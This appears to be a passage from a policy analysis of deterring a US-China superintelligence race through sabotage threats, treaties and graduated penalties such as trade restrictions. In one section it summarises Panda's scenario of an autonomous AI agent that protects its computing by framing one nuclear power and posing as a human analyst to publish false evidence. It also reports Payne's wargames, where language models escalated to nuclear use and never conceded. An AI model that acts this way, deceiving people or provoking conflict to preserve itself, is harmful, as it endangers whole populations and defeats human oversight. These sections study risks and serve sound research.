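The three claims also affect one another. If the United States publicly committed to severe retaliation, China would be less likely to attack, and American leaders would have less reason to hold back. Both governments can therefore use the danger of escalation, China to stop the project and the United States to protect it.

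### Hidden projects and unclear limits

Saboteurs need to know what to attack and when. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that governments would often get this wrong. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm could matter as much and be much harder to detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which had cost far less to develop than leading American models, and senior American policymakers said it had surprised them.

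Arnold worries that the United States might miss a Chinese breakthrough, or that it might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Each side would also know that the other might strike on weak evidence, which would give both a reason to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers exist but attribute them to the development of superintelligence itself. They argue that a frightened state might attack even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that inspections and agreed escalation ladders would make a mistaken attack less likely. They have a point, since refusing to discuss sabotage wouldn't stop governments from planning it. But a policy of sabotage still makes mistakes more dangerous, because a government that speeds up its own research after a false report can slow down again, while a missile strike can't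 be undone.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence also supports the critics' case. During the Cold War, each superpower had weapons that could survive a first strike and be used to retaliate, so neither could disarm the other by attacking first. An AI project that a rival can easily wreck has no such protection, so whoever strikes first might stop the other's project and keep its own. Hendrycks and Khoja consider such comparisons unhelpful because MAIM aims to prevent a project, not to avenge an attack, but that difference doesn't remove the incentive to strike first.

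Critics also object that there is no clear line beyond which an attack would be justified. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. But automation increases gradually, and Delaney points out that a state could expand its projects a little at a time and never give its rival an obvious moment to act. David Abecassis argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the process at months to years, and that inspections could support earlier limits.

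They also defend leaving limits somewhat vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No rival has yet taken down the American power grid, but this is weak evidence that vague limits work, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave it alone. The example also concerns one dramatic act, whereas an AI project can approach a limit gradually. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, players who didn't know the exact threshold each held back a little, and their groups fell short of it.

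### If covert sabotage stops working

MAIM is safest if states can stop a project without using the upper steps of the ladder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that states will keep this ability. A well-funded project could use its own AI systems to find and repair security flaws, and a state could guard its buildings and watch its staff more closely. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, a rival could threaten only missile strikes. It might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that the most advanced AI was being trained there.

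Missiles would also bring back the element of chance in its most dangerous form, the risk of an unintended nuclear war. Delaney notes that if China used its long-range missiles, Americans apparently couldn't be sure the strike was non-nuclear. Even if Chinese leaders meant to destroy only one building, American officers might have to decide within minutes whether a nuclear war had begun. That danger might deter an American project, but it would also make Beijing reluctant to fire.

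The security that prevents covert sabotage also has legitimate uses. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want laboratories to protect their models from terrorists and other thieves. Defences that stop a skilled thief will often stop a saboteur too, so a rival couldn't easily tell whether a company was protecting its models or preparing to break out. Delaney notes that anyone who favours MAIM might want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity.

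Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect MAIM to weaken as algorithms and chips improve, because states will eventually need fewer large data centres for dangerous work, leaving fewer targets to attack. They still think deterrence deserves study, since it might allow more time for safety research and negotiation. They do not try to settle whether MAIM or an unrestrained race carries the greater risk of nuclear war. Much of the case for MAIM depends on this question, and nobody has the evidence to answer it.

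### Attack as a way to enforce a treaty

MAIM's defenders see it as a route to an agreement, because states that can threaten each other's projects have a reason to accept inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty, makes the threat part of the agreement. If credible evidence shows that anyone is building superintelligence, or is about to start, the treaty's article on "Protective Actions" allows a member to sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy its hardware.

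The article makes attack a last resort. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the government, and it must stop once the danger has passed. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions.

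This threat is much more definite than Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. The drafters want any government considering a breach to know what might follow, and they want the attack to stay limited. Schelling's threat depends on the risk of escalation, which the promise not to retaliate is meant to remove.

That promise has its own credibility problem, because a government will decide whether to keep the promise only after it has lost a data centre. It may deny the breach, or claim that the attack was disproportionate and so the promise doesn't apply. The treaty's Executive Council would review the attack only afterward. Its first members would be the United States and China, so if one attacked the other, they would be judging their own dispute.

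The same arrangement could make a mistaken attack more likely. Short-notice inspections of suspicious sites require the Council's consensus, so either government could apparently block one on its own territory. An accused state might refuse an inspection to protect military secrets, but the refusal would look like evidence of guilt, and its rival would not need the Council's permission to attack.

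Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that states sometimes use force to stop dangerous programmes. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so the cases are poor evidence of what would happen if the United States or China struck the other.

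The article covers both countries that never signed and members that leave. Departing members must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable their large groups of chips. The threat is more believable against a weaker country, so in practice the two countries best able to build superintelligence might be the hardest to punish for it.

### Reassuring a rival that might attack

A state might also attack a project that broke no agreement, because it feared what its rival would do with the finished system. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) propose that the United States make such an attack less likely by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could easily do so. They argue that this would also benefit the United States, because even winning a war against a near-equal would be extremely damaging.

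The American promise may fail for much the same reason as the victim's threat in the running example, which fails because the victim won't want to carry it out. A much stronger United States would have less reason to keep its promise. Patell and Guest call this the "power shift" problem. A penalty that seems large today might be trivial to a country that AI has made immensely rich and powerful. They add a "type shift" problem, where a government that sincerely wants restraint may change its mind or lose an election.

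Public promises would not be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained by it, and other states might no longer be able to punish the United States themselves. Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten others' survival. For example, they examine writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave. In the version Delaney describes, the models would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a successor without the same safeguard. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit on itself.

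Partial reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack, because a rival would already be unsure of the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that China sees a 50% chance that AI could give one country overwhelming power, a 50% chance that the United States would then get that power first, and a 60% chance that the United States would use it to destroy the Chinese state. The combined risk is 15%. If American measures cut the 60% chance to 20%, the combined risk would fall to 5%. If China would attack only when the risk was above 10%, those measures would prevent an attack.

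Reassurance, however, weakens deterrence by threat of sabotage. The less China fears an American superintelligence, the less willing it will be to risk war to stop one. If the two countries had agreed to limits, the United States could break them with less fear of attack. Promises of restraint are therefore safer when they supplement limits that both sides can check than when they replace them.

Some RAND critics of MAIM prefer other ways to stabilise the competition. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry and propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. This is nearly the opposite of asking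 states to leave their projects vulnerable. Resilience should reduce the temptation to strike first, but it would also protect a state that was cheating.

### Countries outside the contest

The calculations so far include only the two rivals' losses, but a nuclear war between them would also kill people in countries that had no part in the dispute. Both governments might accept a chance of war that is far too large for those countries, which may gain little from the threat and cannot withdraw it.

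Smaller attacks could also harm countries outside the dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues mention chip factories as possible targets for sabotage, and Taiwan is central to chip production. If a cheat rented computing power abroad, a strike on its project would also be an attack on the country hosting the data centre. Moving data centres away from cities would protect nearby residents, but not foreign hospitals or banks that relied on the same machines.

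Countries outside the contest may also act on their own. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, whose AI programme is weak, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A bargain between the United States and China would not remove that danger unless it also reassured Russia.

A third party could also deliberately provoke a war between the two rivals. Nuclear strategists call this a "catalytic" war, and they have usually imagined the third party as an ally, a smaller nuclear power or a terrorist group. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) adds to this list an AI agent that earns money, pays for its own computing power and keeps running without human help.

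In one of Panda's scenarios, two nuclear powers compete to regulate AI, and their efforts threaten the computers such an agent runs on. The agent provokes a crisis between them, perhaps by attacking one country's networks and making the other look responsible. In another, the agent poses online as a human analyst with a strong record on one country's missile programmes and, during a crisis, publishes false evidence that this country has moved its warheads. Panda presents these as possibilities that deserve thought and does not estimate how likely they are. A human group could use the same methods.

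Threats of sabotage would make this kind of provocation easier. If both governments expected secret attacks on their laboratories, a third party could imitate one and let each blame the other. A government deciding whether to retaliate needs to know who attacked it, even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that deterrence doesn't require a state to identify the saboteur. The more sensitive the arrangement is to suspicion, the more easily a third party could upset it.

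### Nuclear crises played by language models

Since no great power has tried to enforce AI limits by sabotage, researchers can only study such a crisis indirectly. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

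On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time and had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, an accident replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

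At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Neither side chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side made a move at the nuclear level, the other stepped back only 25% of the time.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a severe but lesser step that an accident turned into all-out war. This resembles Schelling's slope, since a player that had escalated far enough could end up in all-out war without choosing it. But Payne built the accidents into the game, so their frequency is not evidence of how often real crises get out of hand.

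Payne also found that believable threats could speed up escalation instead of preventing it. The evidence comes from the three games in which a model played itself:

| Model | Were both sides' threats believable? | First nuclear move | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

In the Claude game, each side believed the other's threats and responded by escalating, which Payne calls a "credibility trap". The same trap could plausibly arise under MAIM, where a state convinced that its rival was about to attack might speed up its AI project, hide it or strike first. A credible threat restrains a state only if the state also believes that backing down will make it safer.

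But three games are very little evidence for a general rule, and two of them don't fit it well. The GPT-5.2 players also believed each other, but in 40 turns neither went beyond nuclear signalling. The Gemini players distrusted each other and made nuclear moves sooner than either of the other pairs. The scenarios also differed. Claude's game was about a rising power that had been told its opportunity might not come again, while GPT-5.2's was about the defence of an alliance.

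Deadlines seemed to matter more. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one, mostly by escalating sharply when it was about to lose. Its opponents had come to predict restraint and did not anticipate the escalation. If governments reacted similarly, an ultimatum to close a data centre by a certain date could be more dangerous than it looked. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the rest of the scenario.

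The games cannot show how likely a real government would be to attack or retaliate. The models risked nothing and had no frightened families, reluctant generals or voters to consider. Their instructions also gave the fictional leaders personalities, including a high tolerance for risk. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. He also cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models behaved significantly more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

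The results are more directly relevant to using AI for advice. Payne notes that defence ministries are already exploring how AI could support decisions in a crisis. If a model's advice resembled its play in these games, a government deciding whether to strike a suspected AI project would hear little about concessions that might make the strike unnecessary.

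## Whether smaller, certain punishments would work better

Governments would not need to rely on chance if they could punish a breach with something smaller than a race, such as resuming a tenth of one. In Schelling's algebra, a penalty that is certain and one tenth as bad as a race deters as well as a 10% chance of a race. In the running example, a race lowers the cheat's payoff from 1, for an unpunished breach, to −9, a drop of 10. A certain penalty that lowers the payoff by just over 1 would therefore deter as well as a race with a probability of just over 10%.

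"One tenth as bad" refers to how a government values the outcome, not to a tenth of the chips or the money. A 10% chance of a race and a certain penalty one tenth as bad are equal in expected value, but governments may not treat them as equal. A government that dreads ruin may find the 10% chance much worse, while one that treats small risks as zero may ignore it.

Lowering the chance of a race reduces the expected harm to both sides in the same proportion. Schelling noted that directly reducing the size of a penalty need not do this. The victim can look for a measure that hurts the cheat more than the victim, or even one that leaves the victim better off. The last two rows of this table use invented figures for such measures.

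| Response to a breach | Cheat ends up with | Victim ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Let it pass | 1 | 0 |
| An 11% chance of a race | −0.1 | −2.2 |
| A certain penalty with 11% of a race's effect on each side | −0.1 | −2.2 |
| Trade restrictions | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Matching the breach with an equal rise in the victim's own cap | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Each of the four punishments would deter a cheat that expected it. But a miniature race is no more believable than a lottery that the victim can call off, because the victim would lose 2.2 by going through with it. By contrast, the victim would rather match the breach than do nothing, because matching ends the cheat's advantage. That threat therefore needs neither chance nor an automatic trigger.

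### Powell's account of limited retaliation

Nuclear strategists' second answer to the problem of unbelievable threats was to punish deliberately but only a little, and leave the enemy to worry about what would come next. Powell (1989), in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation*, modelled this as a bargaining game in which neither state is sure about the other. A state inflicts limited damage, for example by destroying one military base and then stopping, to make its threat of further damage more believable. The results suggest that states prefer relatively small and less destructive options.

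In *The strategy of limited retaliation*, a chapter of his 1990 book on nuclear deterrence, Powell argues that this approach and the threat that leaves something to chance share the same logic, because both offer a range of steps between doing too much and doing too little. Steps in brinkmanship differ in the risk that the two sides will lose control, while steps in limited retaliation differ in how much punishment they inflict.

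A small punishment leaves the other side with more to lose than an unlimited one does. Brinkmanship ultimately relies on an unlimited attack, after which the enemy has little reason to hold back. A state that has suffered a limited blow still has most of what it values, and the fear of losing it may restrain its reply. Under an AI restraint agreement, a cheater that had set off a full race would have no limits left to protect. If it had suffered only a small penalty, its rival would still be mostly holding back, and cheating again could end that restraint.

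The cheat can also learn from a limited punishment whether the victim is likely to punish later breaches. A government that meant to overlook every breach would not sacrifice much to punish the first one, so a penalty that requires a large sacrifice is evidence that more will follow. The less the victim has to sacrifice, the more believable the penalty is beforehand, but the weaker the evidence it provides afterward.

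### Whether an AI race can be divided

AI development is easier to adjust in small steps than a nuclear war. A state could raise its cap on computing power by a fixed amount, lift one restriction for 90 days while keeping the others, or let its laboratories shift some of their chips from serving customers to research. The last of these is the main control in Gan's model, where a laboratory at full speed uses half of its computing power to make AI models more capable.

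Gan assumes that the pace of progress rises with the square root of the computing power used for research, so a quarter of the chips gives half the speed. A release of chips that looks modest to the officials counting them could therefore look much larger to those watching what the models can do.

The severity of the punishment depends even more on its timing. Gan considers an 18-month period of full-speed development, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. His equations imply that the first three months cover about 4% of the distance and the last three about half, because better models speed up research. He also assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. A 90-day release would therefore be a mild punishment early on and close to a full race later. Because chips accumulate during the pause,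 a release after two years would begin at four times the speed of one on the first day.

These figures come from an illustrative scenario, and the real relationships could be quite different. They still suggest that an agreement should limit what a release allows a laboratory to build, not only how long the release lasts.

A temporary release also has permanent effects, because the laboratory keeps what it built and learned. If the cheat has to delete its forbidden model while the victim keeps what it built, the victim comes out ahead. Farrell and Maskin found that roughly this kind of punishment could survive renegotiation. If both keep their gains, every breach moves the two countries closer to the systems the agreement was supposed to delay.

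### How a small step could grow

Suppose one side cheats by going 10% over the cap and the other matches it. Neither can see the other's laboratories perfectly. If each overestimates the other's excess by a fifth and matches what it thinks it sees, after ten moves one of them is 62% over the cap, although both have only been trying to keep level. Companies preparing for a race would add to the pressure to escalate. So would the loss of an obvious stopping point, since "no runs above the cap" is a clearer line than "no runs more than 30% above it".

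Even a very small risk of the response growing into a full race would stop the victim from acting. In the table above, matching the breach leaves the victim with 0.4. If the response has a 1% chance of growing into a full race, the victim can expect only about 0.2. Above about 2%, it would do better to let the breach pass. The risk of escalation does make the cheat fear the penalty more, as in Schelling's theory, but with these numbers it reduces the victim's willingness to act much faster.

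*Threading the Needle*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, analyses the same difficulty in crises between nuclear powers. It argues that a state can get its way by threatening to inflict a limited defeat on its opponent with conventional forces only if it meets two conditions. It needs a military option that is limited enough to keep the risk of escalation tolerable but would still succeed. It also needs nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, so that its opponent would rather accept the defeat than escalate.

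An attacker can limit where it fights, which targets it hits, how many forces it uses and how long the operation lasts. Staying within these limits reduces the confusion in which a junior commander might fire a nuclear weapon without orders, or a leader might misread events. It also shows the opponent that the attacker isn't trying to overthrow its government or seize its territory, and gives the opponent less reason to make other provocative moves, such as opening a second front. But the same limits make it harder to win. The article therefore predicts that successful cases will be rare, and advises American planners to prepare limited options in peacetime.

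The argument is about forcing a rival to change course, so it applies best to a breach that is still going on. By analogy, a limited release of AI development should name the data centres involved, the amount of computing power, the kinds of model and the end date. The two governments should settle these terms when they sign the agreement, because the cheat is more likely to accept that a penalty is limited if it already knows the terms. The release would also have to be large enough to cancel the cheat's advantage. The victim would need a reserve, such as laboratories able to race if the cheat answered with a bigger breach, and a country that had fallen far behind might not have one.

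A victim may also be too timid. In an article on brinkmanship, Powell adds military power to the usual model and finds that a challenger uses less of it when its opponent is likely to be more resolute. In the running example, the cheat is more resolute. If this result holds for AI, the victim would tend to choose a response that was safe but too weak to change the cheat's mind.

### The threat to throttle China

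The victim could also leave AI development alone and punish the cheat through trade. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Lawfare, October 6, 2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not accept an agreement to pace AI that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

Their threat is compellence because it is meant to bring China into an agreement. China may prefer racing freely to a deal, but the deal looks better if the alternative is a race with fewer chips or less trade. The same threat might then keep China in the agreement, because cheating would bring the restrictions back. This extension to enforcement and the following account of how it might work are inferences.

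Trade restrictions are easy to adjust by degrees. Washington could vary the number and quality of advanced chips that American companies sell to China, or the tariffs on other goods. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, an AI Frontiers proposal for export policy in general, would tie the quality of exported chips to the performance of China's own, to maintain a fixed American advantage in computing power rather than the largest possible one. An enforcement rule could lower the permitted quality by one step after a breach and restore it once inspectors were satisfied. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips, so even a one-step reduction might hurt them.

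But a chip restriction does not affect the chips China already has. China could finish a forbidden training run on those and be short of chips only for the next one. It could also stockpile chips before breaking the deal. The penalty will weaken as Chinese chips improve, and Washington cannot threaten to impose a restriction that is already in force. The tighter American controls are before a deal, the more the United States would have to offer to loosen them, so that it could later threaten to tighten them again.

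Broader trade restrictions would avoid some of these problems but cost more. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, writes that a sharp or complete break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade, or about $100 billion a year. A break one tenth as severe would cost about $10 billion a year if losses shrank in proportion, which they may not. McFaul adds that trying to separate even the semiconductor industry would hurt American firms and those of close partners, above all Taiwan.

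### How China could answer

The two countries tested this kind of pressure in 2025. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Trump imposed 145% tariffs on Chinese goods and then reduced them, and judges that Beijing held "all the leverage" on the rare earth minerals American industry needs. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, writes that China's controls on rare earth exports "spooked" Washington into seeking a détente over technology.

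The aftermath is probably the best evidence on whether a government will carry out a small punishment. By the end of the year, the two countries had reversed most of the escalation through negotiation. According to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), the Trump administration then declined to punish Chinese cyberespionage with new export controls or sanctions. It could have tolerated the direct effects of those measures, but it feared that China's response would upset the truce.

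In the table of invented payoffs, the victim loses 0.3 by imposing trade restrictions and gains 1 if they bring the cheat back to the limits. The restrictions are worth imposing if their chance of success is above 30%. If the victim loses another 0.8 to the cheat's counter-restrictions, its total loss is 1.1, and even certain success would not make the restrictions worth imposing. So a small penalty is believable only if the cheat's best reply is also small.

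The Commerce Department's new chip restrictions of November 2026 show that Washington can still tighten its controls. But on December 2, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American policy as facing a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them robustly, with something in between more likely than either. If an administration uses chip controls to bargain over many issues, Chinese leaders may doubt that it will reserve them for punishing a breach of the AI limits.

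China might also refuse to treat the penalty as enforcement. In the Global Times report *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts describe both the American calls to slow AI and the opposition to a moratorium as attempts to contain China. A threat to throttle Chinese trade would fit that view. It would also fail to address Goldstein and Salib's starting point, since pressure alone does not make permanent second place more acceptable to China. The United States would presumably have to offer China terms that let it keep pace.

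An agreement would need a penalty for American cheating too. China's obvious option is restricting rare earth exports, and the events of 2025 suggest that this works quickly. If each side had such a penalty, they could write both into the agreement with a fixed schedule, so that a measured restriction after a confirmed breach would not start a general trade war.

### Poor detection makes a small penalty larger

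The analysis so far applies when the victim is sure that a breach occurred. Imperfect detection weakens a small penalty just as it weakens the threat of a race. If d is again the chance of detection, a penalty that is certain to follow each detected breach deters cheating only if the cheat loses more than 1/d from it.

| Chance of catching a breach | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | Over 1.25 |
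| 50% | Over 2 |
| 20% | Over 5 |
| 10% | Over 10, which is more than a full race |

Matching the breach lowers the cheat's payoff by 1.2 in the example, so it deters cheating only if inspectors catch more than 83% of breaches. The trade restrictions lower the payoff by 1.5 and need a detection rate above 67%. If the victim could use both and their effects added up, 37% would be enough.

Exact matching is therefore too lenient for breaches that are easy to hide. If inspectors catch half of them, the cheat keeps everything it gained from the other half. The victim would have to respond with more than the cheat took, which would make the response harder to present as limited. Small, certain penalties suit large, visible sites best. For well-hidden sites, imperfect detection already leaves punishment to chance, so the victim has to make the penalty large.

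### Four tests

The table compares an automatic chance of a race with the two smaller punishments. The judgments are inferences from the arguments above, since nobody has tried any of these under an AI agreement. Sabotage is also a limited act, but it differs from the smaller punishments because it risks war.

| Test | Automatic chance of a race | Matching the breach | Trade restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
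| Would the victim carry it out? | Only if it cannot stop the trigger | Probably, if a full race is unlikely to follow | Perhaps, if it can bear the cheat's reply |
| Would it outweigh the gain from cheating? | Yes, if the chance is high enough and the cheat fears a race | Only for breaches that inspectors usually catch | For moderate gains, while the cheat still needs the trade |
| What does a false alarm cost? | Usually nothing, but sometimes the whole agreement | A permanent, limited advance in AI | Lost trade, and perhaps a dispute |
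| Can the two sides reverse it? | Hardly | They can restore the cap but not erase what they learned | Mostly |

The third test favours trade restrictions most clearly. With a 50% chance of detection and one false alarm in ten years of compliance, the victim loses about 0.42 a year on average under the threat of a race. It would lose about 0.04 under trade restrictions strong enough to deter cheating, if they still hurt the cheat five times as much as the victim, with each side's harm measured on its own scale. The whole reduction comes from the better ratio of harm to the cheat to harm to the victim. A scaled-down race after every alarm would do as much harm on average as a small chance of a full one, although no single mistake would end the agreement.

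Being able to reverse a penalty reduces the damage further, because the penalty can be lifted if inspectors clear the accused state after a month. Tariffs can come down as fast as they went up, though customers who have found other suppliers may not return. But a guilty state can also hope that the penalty will end early. This is a smaller problem than it is with a race, because the victim loses 0.3 by waiting, compared with 20 in a race, and so can insist on a return to the limits before it lifts the restrictions.

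Small punishments are weakest on the second test. They can make an oversized training run unprofitable, but a government that expects its secret project to bring a decisive military lead will not give it up over tariffs. The threat of a race also deters less in that case. If the prize were five times as large and the harm from a race stayed the same, X would fall from 9 to 1.8, and the chance that a breach leads to a race would have to be above 36% to deter the cheat. However, the victim would have much more to lose by letting such a breach pass, so it might choose to race, and its threat would depend less on chance than it did for the smaller breach.
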